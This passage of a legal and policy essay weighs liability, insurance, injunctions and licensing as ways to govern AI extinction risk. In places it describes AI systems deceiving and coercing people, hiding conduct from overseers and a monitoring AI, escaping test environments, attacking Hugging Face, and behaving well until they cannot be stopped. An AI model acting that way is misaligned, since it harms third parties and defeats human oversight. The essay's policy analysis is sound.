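Even a president could have approved the risk only on behalf of Americans, and a burning atmosphere would have killed Argentinians and Indians too. Suppose that Congress, after a long and honest debate, authorised a company to take a 5% risk of extinction. About 96% of the people in danger would have had no vote, and only about 17 million of the 400 million expected deaths would be American.

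A democratic decision within one country does not solve this problem. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, each of the world's 20 most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead, and the global temperature falls by almost 1°C. Even if that nation had approved the release in a flawless referendum, the other nineteen would still have reason to complain.

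International law gives some support to that complaint. In the *Trail Smelter* case, which ended in 1941, Canada had to pay for damage to farms in Washington State from the fumes of a smelter in British Columbia. The tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm. The risks they cover include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people would describe the danger from AI. Under the articles, a state should require prior authorisation for activities that carry such risks, and notify and consult the countries that could be harmed.

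In an advisory opinion of July 2025, the International Court of Justice held that states have a duty to use all the means at their disposal to prevent significant harm to the climate system, including regulating private companies. A government that fails to act, for instance by continuing to license fossil fuel exploration, may be breaking international law. A lawyer could argue by analogy that a government must also restrain AI companies that endanger people abroad.

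The analogy is promising but untested. The court was interpreting the law on environmental harm, and harm from a hostile AI is not pollution. The court's opinion and the 2001 articles are also not binding. The duty requires only diligence, so a government that has taken serious precautions may have met it even if disaster follows. Foreigners get a claim to protection and consultation, but not a share in the decision.

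An agreement among most of the world's governments would come closer to giving the people at risk a share in the decision. But many governments are not democratic, and a dictator's signature is poor evidence of what the country's people would accept. No government represents future generations either. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise but not veto. Such arrangements can make legislators consider people not yet born, but they don't show that those people would agree.

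### Uninformed majorities and past progress

Giving more people a say may also lead to worse decisions. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that many voters know too little to deserve equal power, and AI is harder to understand than most election issues. Hélène Landemore replies that large, varied groups often reason better than a few experts, because their members notice different things.

The evidence is mixed on whether knowing more about AI makes people more cautious about it. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 79% of people who scored well on a test about AI's present abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of those who scored badly. That suggests more knowledge would make the public more cautious, but respondents earned marks for recognising that AI can already deceive people and resist being shut down, so worried people may have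 scored higher partly because they were worried. Of the people who described their knowledge as advanced or expert, 46% supported unrestricted development.

Lack of expertise is a weaker reason to exclude the public from decisions about values than from decisions about facts. Most voters cannot judge whether an AI training method is safe, and should probably leave that to specialists. But technical expertise does not qualify specialists to decide how much danger other people should accept for a longer life. A legislature could set the acceptable risk and let an expert agency judge whether a project stays below it, although nobody can yet measure that risk reliably.

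A more awkward objection comes from history. In 1721 the Boston doctor Zabdiel Boylston inoculated more than 200 people against smallpox, although town officials had ordered him to stop. About 2% of them died, compared with about 14% of those who caught the disease naturally. His patients were infectious for a while, so he also endangered neighbours who had not consented, and a vote would very likely have stopped him.

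Bostrom and colleagues admit that their advice to defer to the group might have done harm if everyone had followed it in the past. They suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget those who failed. Mavericks may also have been useful mainly because everyone else was too deferential to authority. If so, the value of restraint today depends on whether people are still that deferential, and they point out that scientists now win prizes for originality. Investors also do not punish AI companies for being too bold.

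Their other explanation is luck. If thousands of successful inventions all depended on science turning out to be beneficial, they may amount to one large bet that happened to succeed, rather than thousands of separate ones. The possibility of extinction makes the record even harder to trust, because an invention that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. Anyone looking back will therefore see a history without such an invention, however likely it was.

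The possible harm from Boylston's experiment was also limited. If inoculation had made the epidemic worse, Boston would have suffered terribly, and doctors elsewhere would have learned not to repeat it. Such trial and error has produced much of the progress on which the objection rests, and requiring permission for all of it would have greatly slowed that progress. A rule confined to projects that could kill everyone would have exempted Boylston, Galileo and nearly every other innovator.

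## Liability for harm to third parties

The law can protect people from other people's projects by requiring their permission, or by letting a project go ahead and making its owner pay for the damage. The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed set out this distinction in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). Under a property rule, anyone who wants something of yours must first get your agreement, at a price you accept. Under a liability rule, they may take or damage it without asking, provided they pay a price that a court sets.

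In 1970, New York's highest court had to choose between stopping a cement plant near Albany and making it pay for the harm it caused. Neighbours had complained of dirt, smoke and vibration. The plant had cost more than $45 million, and the total harm to the neighbours came to $185,000. If the court had ordered the plant to stop, any neighbour could have demanded a very large sum for letting it reopen. The judges let it keep running on condition that it paid the $185,000. One judge dissented, calling this "licensing a continuing wrong".

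Calabresi and Melamed thought that requiring payment instead of prior consent made most sense where bargaining in advance is too expensive, and Nozick later took a similar view of everyday risks. AI development looks like an ideal case for a payment rule by this reasoning, because a developer would have to bargain with eight billion people.

Liability might correct a developer's incentives, because a company that expects to pay for harm to third parties has a financial reason to avoid it. Economists call this internalising the cost, meaning that the company bears a cost that would otherwise fall on others. However, paying compensation afterwards would not mean that anyone had consented to the risk.

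### What an injured stranger has to prove

Tort law covers most private lawsuits over wrongs other than broken contracts, such as car crashes and medical mistakes. If an AI agent escaped from a company's test environment and disabled a hospital's computers, and a patient died, the family would probably sue for negligence in most of the United States. They would have to prove that the company owed the patient a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the death in a way the company could have foreseen.

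The failure is usually the hardest part to prove, because the family must point to some reasonable precaution that the company skipped. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand suggested a test that law students still learn. Skipping a precaution is negligent if

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm

Suppose better isolation of an AI system would have cut the chance of an escape that does $500 million of damage from 2% to 1%. That would have reduced the expected damage by $5 million, so a company that could have bought the isolation for $3 million was negligent. If the isolation would have cost $8 million, the company was not negligent, and the victims get nothing.

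Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care, so the victims would recover their $500 million either way. Strict liability can also change whether the company runs the test at all. Suppose the test is worth $6 million to the company and the isolation costs $8 million. Under negligence law, the company skips the isolation, runs the test and owes nothing for any escape. Under strict liability, it faces an expected bill of $10 million (2% of $500 million), which is more than the test is worth, so it cancels the test. Courts deciding negligence cases rarely ask whether the defendant should have done the dangerous thing at all, which is the main question for superintelligence.

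American courts apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities such as blasting. Under the usual test, the activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. Training a frontier model could meet both conditions, particularly if the developer's own staff say that nobody knows how to make such a model safe, but it is not an established example of an abnormally dangerous activity. Gabriel Weil told the podcaster Daniel Filan, in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a judge would decide whether it qualifies and a jury would then set the damages.

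Families can also sue the maker of a defective product, and both customers and bystanders can bring such claims. But courts are still working out when software counts as a product, and a model that escapes during internal testing has not been sold to anyone.

Several companies may share the blame for a harm, for example if one trains a model, another adapts it and a third sells it. Weil explained to Filan that in many states the victim could collect the full damages from any company found liable, which would then have to recover the other companies' shares from them. In other states, each company pays only its own share.

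Tort law usually gives third parties no claim for being put at risk unless they are harmed, even in cases where philosophers think the risk itself violated their rights. For example, if an AI agent gained access to a hospital's computers but did nothing there, the patients would have been in danger but would have suffered no harm for a court to compensate.

### Why ordinary damages fail for extinction

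Ordinary damages aim to put victims back where they would have been if the harm had not happened. They deter a company only if it expects to be able to pay them. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the damages it owes. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that such a defendant takes too little care, because it ignores any loss beyond its assets.

Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion has a new model with a 1% chance of killing ten million people. At $1 million a life, the harm would be $10 trillion and the expected harm $100 billion. But the developer can lose only $2 trillion, so its expected liability is $20 billion, and it would refuse to pay $50 billion for a precaution that eliminated the danger. A start-up worth $10 billion would have an expected liability of just $100 million for the same risk, so the law would deter it even less.

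Liability for extinction would not deter developers, because nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case. A developer would also lose its own value in the disaster whether or not the law made it liable, so the threat of damages adds nothing to its existing incentive to avoid it. Weil accepts both points, and adds that ordinary damages fail well before extinction, since the claims from a million deaths would bankrupt almost any company and no insurer would cover them.

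### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, after smaller accidents that the company can pay for. Courts would award punitive damages, which are added to compensation for the victim's actual loss, when an accident suggests that it could easily have been far worse.

Weil imagines an AI system that a company asks to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining. It hides this from the staff and from a weaker AI system meant to monitor it. A hundred participants fall ill and suffer $100,000 of harm each, for a total of $10 million. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each of the hundred receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

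This example charges the company the right amount only if the accident was bound to happen. If it had a 10% chance, the company would have expected to pay just $200 million for a risk that cost others $2 billion. Weil told Filan that he wants to spread the liability for unrealised catastrophes across the accidents that victims can sue over. To charge the whole cost, the court needs

award = expected cost of the catastrophe ÷ probability of the accident

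In the interview, Weil described a hypothetical system with a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction and a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. At $1 million a life, the second risk has an expected cost of $100 million. Extinction would cost $8 quadrillion, so a one-in-a-million chance of it has an expected cost of $8 billion. That is nearly all of the total expected cost. If the accidents that reveal the danger have a 1% probability, the award for the extinction risk alone must be $800 billion to cover its expected cost.

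| Extinction risk | Award if the accident has a 10% probability | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $80 billion | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $800 billion | $8 trillion | $80 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $80 trillion | $800 trillion | $8 quadrillion |

The judgment-proof problem has come back. A $2 trillion developer could pay only the $80 billion and $800 billion awards. In general, the largest extinction risk that a court can fully charge for is

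(probability of the accident × value of the company) ÷ cost of extinction

If the chance of an accident is 1%, the limit for this developer is 1 in 400,000. Even if an accident were certain, the limit would be 1 in 4,000. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is over 400 times higher than that. So the proposal works as designed only for developers whose risk is already small by their own staff's standards.

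Liability could still do some good when the award would take everything the company has. Suppose a developer worth $2 trillion faces a 0.1% risk of causing extinction and a 10% chance of an accident that reveals this risk and leads to such an award. Its expected loss is $200 billion through the courts, compared with $2 billion through extinction, which gives it a strong reason to be careful. But a higher extinction risk can't increase the award, so the developer's only remaining legal incentive is to avoid the accident.

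Current law is far from allowing such awards. Courts generally require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and a careful developer with a dangerous model might show neither. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation. Weil's clinical trial example has a ratio of 200 to 1, and an $800 billion award for the same $10 million of harm would have a ratio of 80,000 to 1. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could drop the malice requirement, but a statute could not simply override the constitutional limit on excessive awards. Legislators might have more success if they set the size of the penalty in advance, since the Court is partly concerned that defendants have no fair warning.

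Juries would also have to estimate the risk. Experts for each side would disagree, and a jury persuaded by Newport would award nothing for the risk of extinction. Weil makes two reasonable replies. First, any policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of its size, and a jury at least knows how the system failed, which a regulator approving it beforehand would not. Second, individual juries can be badly wrong without spoiling the incentive, as long as their errors don't consistently lean one way. But there might be only two or three such trials in a decade, which would give the errors little chance to cancel out.

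### Preventing the accident but not the catastrophe

Weil would scale punitive damages to how much the precautions against an accident would also have reduced the larger risk. If a delivery robot hits a cyclist because rain has blurred its camera, a better camera would prevent similar crashes but would not reduce the risk of extinction, so the cyclist should get only ordinary damages. When a system deceives its overseers, as in the clinical trial, precautions that would have prevented the deception might also prevent a much worse one later.

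The difficulty is that a developer can choose among precautions, and the one that best prevents accidents may not be the one that best prevents catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of a revealing accident and a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction. With an award of $800 billion, the developer expects to pay $8 billion. It can afford one of two measures, which cost the same:

- A filter blocks the kinds of misbehaviour that outsiders notice. It cuts the chance of an accident to 0.1% and leaves the extinction risk alone.
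- Alignment research makes the model less inclined to misbehave, and halves both risks.

The filter lowers the expected award from $8 billion to $0.8 billion, while the research lowers it only to $4 billion. The developer therefore buys the filter, which makes the warning signs rarer but does not reduce the risk of extinction.

A well-informed court could respond by raising the award. For a developer that had used the filter, the correct award would be $8 billion divided by 0.1%, or $8 trillion. If the developer could pay, the filter would save it nothing. But a company worth $2 trillion can't pay more than that, so its expected bill is $2 billion, and the filter is still a better financial choice for it than the research.

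Weil acknowledges that cheap precautions against small harms might do little to prevent large ones, and that his scheme would work badly if developers expected few warning accidents. He sees no strong reason to think either is likely. Recent evidence partly supports him on the second point. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Loss of control is evidently not rare, but nobody has reason to sue over an incident that causes no injury. And if the most dangerous system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped, as Karnofsky fears, there would be no small accidents for which to hold its developer liable.

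### Insurance and money set aside

Liability will not deter a developer that thinks its product is safe, because it does not expect to pay damages. Weil would therefore like legislators to require liability insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities. A developer could not deploy a system unless it persuaded an insurer to sell it an affordable policy, or investors to put up enough money instead. Weil admits that this is partly a form of advance approval, with the insurer as gatekeeper.

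Insurers have sometimes made dangerous industries safer. In the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured and had a financial interest in finding the faulty ones. Insurance works this way when the insurer can tell safe customers from dangerous ones and charge them accordingly. If it can't, insurance may make customers less careful, because the insurer pays for their accidents. Insurers have little experience of AI disasters, and in late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI losses from ordinary business policies.

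They also have limited money. Weil told Filan that policies tend to cover at most about $10 billion. Filan noted that this would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million a life. Weil would start by treating harms above that level as uninsurable and charging for them through punitive damages. If a developer managed to buy $100 billion of cover, its threshold could rise to $100 billion.

Compulsory insurance does little to reduce the risk of extinction unless it is combined with punitive damages like these. An insurer sets its premium according to what it expects to pay. On a $10 billion policy, a one-in-a-million risk of an ordinary disaster adds about $10,000 to the premium. The same risk of extinction adds nothing, because nobody would be left to make a claim. But if the policy also covered punitive damages, a 1% chance of an award that used up the full $10 billion would add $100 million,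 and the insurer would want to know a lot about the developer's safety work. Several states, including California, forbid companies to insure against punitive damages, so legislators would have to make an exception.

Governments can also require a company to deposit money before it starts, as they often do with mines that will need cleaning up. A deposit prevents the owners from paying out the profits and leaving the company with no money for victims. It also stops a developer from putting its most dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets. Tan's plan, which would hold the first company to launch liable, depends on such a deposit. The cost limits how large the deposit can be. At 5% interest, depositing the full $800 billion award in advance would cost the developer $40 billion a year.

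### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power raised the same problem in the 1950s. Companies did not want to build reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover more than a small part of the possible damage. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, operators had to arrange cover for harm to the public and in return got a cap on their liability.

The scheme now has two layers. The operator of each large nuclear power plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly instalments of about $25 million. With roughly 95 reactors, this brings the total to a little over $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, but Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims. In 2024 it extended the scheme to 2065.

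At $1 million a life, the $16 billion American fund would compensate for 16,000 deaths. The Japanese government estimates that the 2011 Fukushima disaster will cost more than 23 trillion yen, roughly $150 billion, or about nine times the American fund. Japan had no cap on the operator's liability, but the operator could not pay, and the government had to rescue it. The public is left with much the same bill whether the law caps an operator's liability or the operator runs out of money.

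Weil thinks the American bargain would be wrong for AI. A cap on liability protects the developer from the largest losses, which most need deterring. He says the scheme makes sense only to someone who sees liability mainly as a way to compensate victims. A cap was also more defensible for nuclear power, because regulators knew how to make a reactor safe. Nobody can yet write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, short of banning it.

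He underrates the second layer. Each operator must help pay for an accident at a rival's plant, so it has a reason to care how well its rivals run their reactors. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators set up an institute that inspects their plants and compares their performance. AI developers who had to pay for each other's accidents might take a similar interest in each other's testing. Such a pool doesn't need a cap as low as the nuclear one, or any promise that the public will bear the rest.

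### Whether liability should be central

Weil criticized Price-Anderson in a reply to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who had suggested the act as a possible model. In their 2024 Lawfare article, they argued that tort law should have an important but secondary role in governing advanced AI, mainly to fill gaps until governments could set up proper regulation. They doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms, and thought that courts might develop the rules too slowly and that some developers would underestimate their legal risk. They also worried that strict liability might discourage innovation.

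Weil responds to the worry that liability law acts too slowly by asking legislators to settle the rules in advance. A developer's behaviour depends on what it expects to pay, so the law can influence it before the first case reaches court. For overconfident developers, he proposes compulsory insurance. On innovation, he argues that strict liability, combined with the subsidies he favours, discourages a project only when its risks exceed its expected benefits. This is correct if courts estimate the risks accurately, but if they overestimate them, strict liability could stop a project that would have done more good than harm.

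His best argument is that strict liability gives developers a reason to discover new safety practices. A regulator can order companies to adopt established practices, but it is harder to order them to discover new ones. A court applying negligence law has the same difficulty, because it considers only what reasonable care required at the time. Strict liability makes a developer pay for every accident, however careful it was, so the developer profits from any new method that prevents one.

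Weil concedes several gaps. A foreign developer may be out of reach of American courts, a government that takes over AI development may be immune from lawsuits, and private companies may be unable to keep out another state's hackers. Some harms are also too indirect for liability to cover. In one of his examples, Meta publishes a model, Chinese companies learn from it, OpenAI hurries to stay ahead of them, and a rushed OpenAI system then hurts someone. No court would hold Meta liable for this harm, which it caused by speeding up its rivals. The careful developer's whole defence depends on that kind of harm being small.

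Weil makes a good case for relying mainly on liability for disasters that most people survive. He is less convincing on extinction, because his proposal needs frequent warning accidents that accurately indicate the risk, and companies rich enough to pay for them. The awards also become too large to pay at risk levels far below those that worry Anthropic's staff. Van der Merwe and colleagues are more convincing on extinction, although regulators will find that risk just as hard to measure.

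### Lawsuits and bills in 2026

The most important American case so far was brought by a state rather than by an injured third party. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His office alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. In the complaint, the office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI was testing models it knew to be dangerous in an environment with known flaws. It also argues that people who depend on computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, a cost that economists would call an externality.

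California relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a long-established claim against conduct that interferes with the rights of the general public. A state suing for public nuisance can act against a continuing danger without first identifying a victim for each harm it fears. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

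The court has not yet tested these allegations. If Bonta wins, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would work more like a permission rule than a payment rule, because the company could not pay instead of complying. The financial penalties depend little on the size of the danger. The unfair competition law allows up to $2,500 per violation, so if each of the 80 incidents counted as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000. A court might count violations differently and reach a much larger sum, but it would not be calculating the expected cost of a catastrophe.

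Florida's suit against OpenAI, filed in June, is closer to ordinary tort law. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) lists negligence, strict liability and public nuisance among the suit's claims. The suit concerns ChatGPT, which is already on sale, so it may help settle whether strict liability applies to chatbots without deciding anything about models still in testing.

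Members of Congress have proposed several ways to make such cases easier. A bill from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

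The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and one Republican published as a discussion draft on 2 December, goes further in some respects. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and give the government new powers over AI companies before any harm occurs. The liability clause addresses a gap, because an AI agent can do something that would be a crime or a tort if a person did it, even though nobody at the company intended it. How much the clause helps victims will depend on whether they still have to prove carelessness. If they don't, the family of the hospital patient could recover damages without identifying the precaution the company skipped.

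A federal law could also make victims worse off, since most American tort law is state law and Congress can override it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September Senate negotiators were considering a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws. Weil told Filan that losing state tort claims this way would be really bad, and that Congress could easily avoid it with a clause preserving them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that neither the SAFE AI Act nor its two main rivals would override stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) also presents the act as a minimum that states can add to.

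The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A court can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely but the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical defects at €70 million, and the new one removes that option.

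The directive would help a bystander hurt by a commercial AI product much more than it would have helped Hugging Face. Only people, not companies, can claim under it. A manufacturer is also not liable for a product it never put on the market, which probably rules out claims over agents that escape from internal tests. In most countries it has a further defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which is a large exception for a technology whose dangers even its makers do not understand.

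Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in 2026, would protect the developer of a frontier model from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. The protection would apply only if the developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety plans and reports. OpenAI backed the bill in the spring, and Anthropic opposed it.

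Such a law would give developers some reason to publish safety plans and let them invest without fearing ruin from an accident they had tried to prevent. But a merely careless developer could owe damages for 99 deaths and nothing for 100. Victims would also lose the right to sue for carelessness after many large but survivable accidents. Weil hopes to use liability for such accidents to make developers pay for the risk of something worse.

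## Rules that apply before the harm

Courts award damages only after somebody has suffered harm, whereas licences, speed limits and building codes apply beforehand. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, proposed four tests for choosing between liability and regulation: whether companies or the government know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for the harm it caused, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

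### Shavell's four tests

A company usually knows its own business better than officials do. Suppose a safety measure would prevent $10 million of expected harm at each of two companies, but costs one of them $4 million and the other $15 million. If both must pay for any harm they cause, the first buys the measure and the second does not. A regulator who can't tell the companies apart has to treat them the same way. Requiring the measure wastes $5 million at the second company, while not requiring it forgoes a gain of $6 million at the first. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, adds that under strict liability the state only has to measure the harm that occurs, whereas a regulator also has to estimate what precautions cost and how well they work.

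AI developers likewise know more than regulators, because they have the models, the test results and many of the experts. But no developer knows how to align a superintelligence, and each one sees mainly its own incidents, while a regulator could see every developer's. Developers' knowledge is therefore a reason to prefer liability for everyday harms, but it gives neither liability nor regulation a clear advantage for extinction risk.

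Developers' limited ability to pay for harm favours regulation, because even a disaster that killed ten million people would bankrupt any of them. The chance that they would escape a lawsuit also favours it. No one could sue after an extinction, and companies tend to escape lawsuits when the harm takes years to appear or has no obvious source, as it might if someone used a freely available model to design a virus.

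Liability is normally cheaper to run than regulation when accidents are very unlikely, because a regulator must keep inspecting companies that never harm anyone, while courts act only after an accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* likewise suggests that lawsuits may be the cheaper system in such cases. For AI the saving would be small, since there are only about five frontier laboratories to inspect. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission spends roughly $1 billion a year. If each life is valued at $1 million, a 1-in-10,000 annual risk of extinction has an expected cost of $800 billion a year, so an AI agency with the same budget would be worth funding if it cut that risk by one part in 800.

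Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* finds that using liability and regulation together is generally best. The regulator can then set a lower minimum standard than it would without liability, because fear of damages leads many companies to exceed it. This makes sense for accidents that companies can pay for. For extinction, the threat of damages adds so little deterrence that a regulator has no reason to relax the standard.

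### Asking a court to stop a project

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. Shavell describes it as regulation that a private person starts. It is the only instrument third parties can try to use without waiting for a legislature.

Courts sometimes stop dangerous work in advance. *Safety and Health Regulation* describes a railway that objected when a mine began removing the pillars that held up the ground beneath its tracks. The court sided with the railway because lives were at risk and damages paid after a derailment could not undo the harm. But such orders are rare, and judges have found it much harder to deal with a danger to the whole world.

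In 1999 Walter Wagner, a former radiation safety officer, sued to stop a particle collider on Long Island that he feared might destroy the Earth. He failed, and in March 2008 he and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. They feared its collisions might create a microscopic black hole that would grow until it swallowed the planet. The judge dismissed the case without deciding whether they were right. The United States had paid less than a tenth of the collider's cost and did not control it, so the environmental law they relied on did not apply.

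An appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2010 because Wagner had shown only a speculative fear, and because an order against the American government would not have stopped a European laboratory. That year, Germany's constitutional court rejected a similar complaint. It held that a complainant must explain how the experiment could conceivably cause the harm, even if the alleged harm is the destruction of the Earth.

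In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the legal scholar Eric Johnson explains why a judge who reached the science would still have struggled. Almost everyone qualified to testify about the danger was a physicist with an interest in the experiment. Cost-benefit analysis also fails, because a tiny probability multiplied by the loss of the whole world can outweigh any benefit, and a court using it might have to stop anything that a determined plaintiff could describe as apocalyptic. Johnson suggests that judges examine things they understand better, such as whether the safety reviewers were independent and whether the reasons for confidence kept changing.

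Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg add a further difficulty in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which uses the collider as its main example. A calculation that puts the risk at one in a billion might itself contain a mistake, so the real figure is

risk = (chance the argument is sound × risk if it is) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is)

If the argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 when it is flawed, the total risk is about one in a million. That is 1,000 times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

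The physicists had a very good argument. Cosmic rays have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, producing far more collisions of this kind than the collider ever could, and the Earth is still here. AI developers have no comparable argument. A plaintiff could also quote the developers' own employees, including Hubinger's estimate of over 10%, while Wagner had to dispute the views of nearly every expert. And a California court can give orders to OpenAI, whereas a Hawaii court could not give orders to a laboratory in Geneva.

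A plaintiff would still find it hard to halt a project before trial, because American courts normally require proof that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. Extinction is irreparable, but a 10% chance of it is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. A judge also could not easily supervise a laboratory for years. The National Academy of Engineering's *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) concludes that "courts are not very good at acting like agencies" and gives this as a reason to set up agencies.

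### Permission before a project starts

Prior approval means that a company must get permission from a public authority before it starts a risky activity. Running a nuclear reactor or selling a new type of airliner requires it. The company usually has to show that its project is safe, and this burden of proof matters most when the evidence is poor. Suppose the evidence about a new model is consistent with any risk from 0.001% to 5%. The launch will go ahead if officials must prove danger before they can intervene, but it will wait if the developer must prove safety.

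Putting the burden of proof on the developer suits third parties, who cannot gather the evidence themselves. The developer also knows more than they do, and a company that wants permission has a reason to reveal what it knows. But this rule will delay or block some safe and useful models, and people those models might have saved will die.

Legislators must also decide which step in developing a model requires approval. Approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, because OpenAI was still testing the agents responsible. A model that might escape during testing, or that speeds up the design of its successor, is dangerous before its release. To cover that danger, the law would have to require approval before a company uses a model internally, or before training begins. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so approval for training would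 have to rely on forecasts and on the company's security and past conduct.

Licensing was once popular with the industry. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that OpenAI openly advocated licences for powerful models before Washington turned against AI regulation.

### Numerical limits on risk

An authority that grants permission needs a standard for deciding, and for older technologies the standard often includes a number.

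| Authority | What it limits | Highest risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK Health and Safety Executive | a member of the public's chance of death from an activity imposed on them for society's benefit | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| UK Health and Safety Executive | an accident that kills 50 or more people at once | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| UK Office for Nuclear Regulation | accidents at a nuclear site that kill 100 or more people | 1 in 100,000 a year |
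| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | severe damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor |
| US and European aviation regulators | any single type of system failure that would destroy an airliner | 1 in a billion per flight hour |

These figures have different legal force. For example, the American nuclear figure is a design goal, and the British ones guide inspectors' judgement. A project does not automatically pass by meeting the Health and Safety Executive's 1 in 10,000. Its operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The Executive regards a risk as broadly acceptable only at about one in a million a year.

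A 10% risk of extinction over a decade can be converted to an annual figure:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105

This is about 1% a year, which is roughly 100 times the limit of 1 in 10,000, 1,000 times the nuclear limit for accidents that kill 100 people, and 10,000 times the broadly acceptable level. The comparison with a limit for individuals is fair because everyone would die in an extinction, so each person's annual risk is also 1%. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the nuclear industry and many others take strict precautions against dangers hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly.

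The individual limit may be much too lax for a risk that everyone faces. If a chemical plant exposes each of its 1,000 neighbours to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death a year, it can be expected to kill one of them every ten years. The same risk to eight billion people means 800,000 expected deaths a year. The Health and Safety Executive's separate limit for accidents that kill 50 people allows only 0.01 expected deaths a year. If regulators applied that figure to extinction, the limit would be a probability of about 1 in 800 billion a year. The Executive never meant its figures to be extended so far, and no developer could demonstrate so low a risk. A legislature would have to choose its own limit, which would depend on how its members valued future generations and the benefits of AI.

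### Why nobody can measure AI risk this way

Regulators derived aviation's one-in-a-billion figure from accident records. At the time, airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused about a tenth of these accidents. Regulators therefore set a target of one in ten million flight hours for all system failures together. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 potentially catastrophic types of failure and divided the target among them, which gave one in a billion for each. Engineers can test whether a part meets its share because they can run thousands of valves until they break.

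Nuclear engineers have fewer accidents to count, so they break a possible disaster into steps and multiply the probabilities. If a pipe breaks once in 100 years, and the main pump and its backup each fail independently once in 100 times, the cooling fails about once in a million years. Even this method can mislead. Commercial reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and five cores have melted in the three best-known accidents (one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima). That is about one melted core per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the American goal of one per 10,000. At Fukushima, a single tsunami disabled both the main safety systems and their backups, so their failures were not independent.

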